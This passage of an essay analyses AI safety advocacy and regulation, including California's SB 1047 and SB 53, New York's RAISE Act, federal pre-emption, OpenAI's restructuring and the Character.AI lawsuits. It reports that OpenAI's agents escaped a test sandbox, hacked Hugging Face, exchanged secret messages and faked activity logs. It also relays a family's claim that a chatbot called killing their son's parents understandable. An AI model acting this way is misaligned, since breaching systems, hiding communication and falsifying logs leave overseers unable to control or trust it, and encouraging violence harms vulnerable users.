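OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom to oppose it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco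 news site Mission Local.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The campaigners called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and did not account for whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same two limits, so the veto probably had more to do with how much SB 1047 required of companies.

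### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment and later an Anthropic trustee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check those claims. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

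This table draws on the committee's analysis and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

| | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols, cybersecurity and a shutdown capability | No such requirements |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the company publishes a transparency report |
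| Outside audits | Required every year | Optional, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

If the computing for a training run cost $1 billion, a first offence under SB 1047 could have cost the developer $100 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at November's rate.

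Advocates still gained legal requirements, which the voluntary commitments lacked. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer with revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. No developer may make materially false statements about these risks. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" promises that companies had already made.

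Companies could accept SB 53 because each developer writes its own rules, and nobody in the state government approves them beforehand. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it a step towards balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

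The committee wrote in its analysis that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Officials rarely attribute changes to opponents so openly, which makes this better evidence of industry influence than most of what researchers have found by comparing drafts. The opponents the committee listed are business and technology associations, such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, but it didn't match each change to a particular group. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill.

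### What developers have done under SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to assess each new model for the four risks named in the European Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so the framework is a response to the European code as well as to the California law.

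The Midas Project, a small non-profit, compared this framework with what OpenAI then published about its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group found OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

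The older framework might satisfy the law in substance, and no court has ruled on the question. But SB 53 lets California's attorney general take such a dispute to court. By contrast, when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, no official had the job of deciding who was right.

No penalty under SB 53 is on public record so far. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said of the law, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The state's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymised, so the public may not learn which companies reported incidents.

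There is little evidence that SB 53 has changed how companies train or test models. According to the law's own findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law has more clearly changed the consequences for developers that ignore their frameworks.

### The incident that California's law missed

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

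1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

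The breach hurt nobody physically, so only the fourth came close to applying. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

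The concession to industry in September 2025 may have mattered here, since it limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He has a point, because that bill counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thinks the bill's audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents. Both men campaigned for SB 1047. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw the agents used.

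In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that escapes its test environment and stays inside the developer's own network.

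Constantin describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI once opposed, although the Assembly committee's list of opponents didn't include the company. Advocates had asked for broader reporting for two years, and OpenAI came to support part of this within weeks of its own accident. The accident probably did more to persuade OpenAI than the advocates had, but their earlier work meant there was already a law to amend.

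California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach. His team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic by late September, according to Cheng (2026) in *Rob Bonta*.

### New York's RAISE Act and the fight over federal law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Advocates kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act's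 requirements take effect in January 2027.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in both Illinois and New York. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, predates SB 53's passage, so SB 53 influenced its final terms, making them weaker.

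Congress could override all of these laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, after state officials and child-safety groups had campaigned against it. President Trump then tried without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out what followed:

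- In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws also lost access to some broadband funding.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal rules can already override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

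The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answers that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. No court has settled the argument. In Colorado, Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's AI Act in court, and in May the governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have been enough to bring about the change, but the governor had had doubts about the original since he signed it in 2024, so they may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

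The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

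In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January, which probably explains the new approach better than any advocacy campaign does.

Advocates could even gain from the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Californian campaign twice failed to win that requirement.

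### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Advocates can sometimes use existing law. Charities in the United States must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to end its non-profit's control of the business, its critics turned to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI operates, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

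The critics asked for different things. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wanted Bonta to protect the charity's assets and have OpenAI transfer them to independent non-profits. A separate open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the non-profit in charge. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

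In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end non-profit control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Companies seldom credit outsiders for a reversal, and this one was expensive, so OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the pressure worked. However, OpenAI had reasons to flatter the civic leaders, and only the attorneys general could have blocked the plan.

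The two officials let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025. They attached several conditions besides the foundation's right to choose the company's directors and its safety committee's power to halt a release:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
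- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The signatories of *Not For Private Gain* got much of what they wanted in the agreement's written terms. The coalition did less well, since the assets stayed with a foundation most of whose directors also run the company. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, but not the company's, in September 2026, a month before the deadline for a second separate director, so this condition seems to have affected who oversees OpenAI. There is still no public example of a model that OpenAI changed or delayed because of the agreement.

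### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. She argued that a defective product and the company's failure to warn families about it had caused his death. More families sued later, including two in Texas. One of the Texas families said a chatbot had suggested to their son that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

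Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's case continue. The ruling gave other developers reason to worry about product liability too. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

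The company changed its product repeatedly while these cases were under way:

| Date | Pressure at the time | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Announced warnings about self-harm and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | The Texas lawsuit; an investigation by the Texas attorney general | Announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
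| October 2025 | More lawsuits; a federal inquiry; a new Californian law on companion chatbots; a Senate bill to ban them for minors | Announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s |

Litigation most plausibly caused the December 2024 changes, which came within days of the Texas lawsuit and addressed the families' complaints. Character.AI announced the October 2024 features on the same day Garcia sued. It couldn't have built them in a day, so it must have started earlier, perhaps because of the death itself or because it expected a lawsuit.

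The ban on open-ended chat was by far the largest change and is the hardest to attribute. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, but the lawsuits had produced much of the news coverage, and Garcia had testified to the Senate the month before. The families probably influenced the decision through journalists and legislators as well as the courts.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024 and turned away many of its younger users. Bankruptcy seriously limits how well lawsuits can control developers, because people with claims against a bankrupt company may recover little, and a new owner can keep its product running.

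It also turned users' private conversations into an asset for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. A buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs the court's approval. The company says user data will go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of under-18s. The objection may have led to that exception, but adults' chats are still part of the sale.

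### Testing chatbots before an election

Publishing a test costs much less than suing. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with questions about how to vote. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

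Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. This was a reasonable objection, but the non-profit said it got comparable results on the website.

Microsoft's response is modest evidence of influence, because a company can claim improvements without changing much. The non-profit could check by asking Copilot the same questions again. Tests like this work best on errors that a company has no reason to defend. Microsoft gains nothing from sending voters to the wrong polling place, whereas Character.AI's business depended on the long conversations that worried parents.

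### The costs of campaigning

The California campaign took two years. The governor vetoed one bill, and advocates accepted a much weaker one. Trade associations can keep lobbyists in Sacramento throughout a session, while advocacy groups rely on grants and a few staff.

In 2025, while Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was under way, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home during dinner. By his account, the subpoena demanded private messages about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said being subpoenaed had made it hard for the group to buy insurance.

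Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had joined the opposition to the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask about a connection. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon's explanation is much weaker for a request about SB 53 and for a subpoena to the Midas Project, which had taken no part in Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

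After the subpoenas, Encode kept campaigning and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI at all are much harder to identify.

### Whether advocates speak for the public

Advocacy groups such as Encode and the Midas Project are unelected. The people behind SB 1047 were mainly worried about catastrophes, and critics could fairly ask whether ordinary Californians shared that priority. Opinion polls could help answer that question, but the results of polls on SB 1047 varied widely.

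In late August 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70 percent of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent support. The institute's question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, while the Chamber's described a new state agency and fines that could cost small startups millions of dollars. Few respondents are likely to have known much about the bill beforehand, so both polls mostly measured reactions to these descriptions.

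Polls on the general direction of AI policy are more reliable, because people can answer without knowing a bill's details. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) suggests that most Americans agree with advocates who want more caution. This doesn't mean that most Americans want annual audits, or that they would put loss of control ahead of jobs or privacy.

A group doesn't need a public mandate to be useful, however. Garcia sued over her own son's death and did not have to represent anyone else. Whether the Midas Project's complaint is right about OpenAI's documents doesn't depend on who supports the group. Representation matters more for legislation, which elected politicians decide. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, so the advocates had persuaded the state's elected senators. The business groups that later weakened the bill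 were no more representative than its sponsors.
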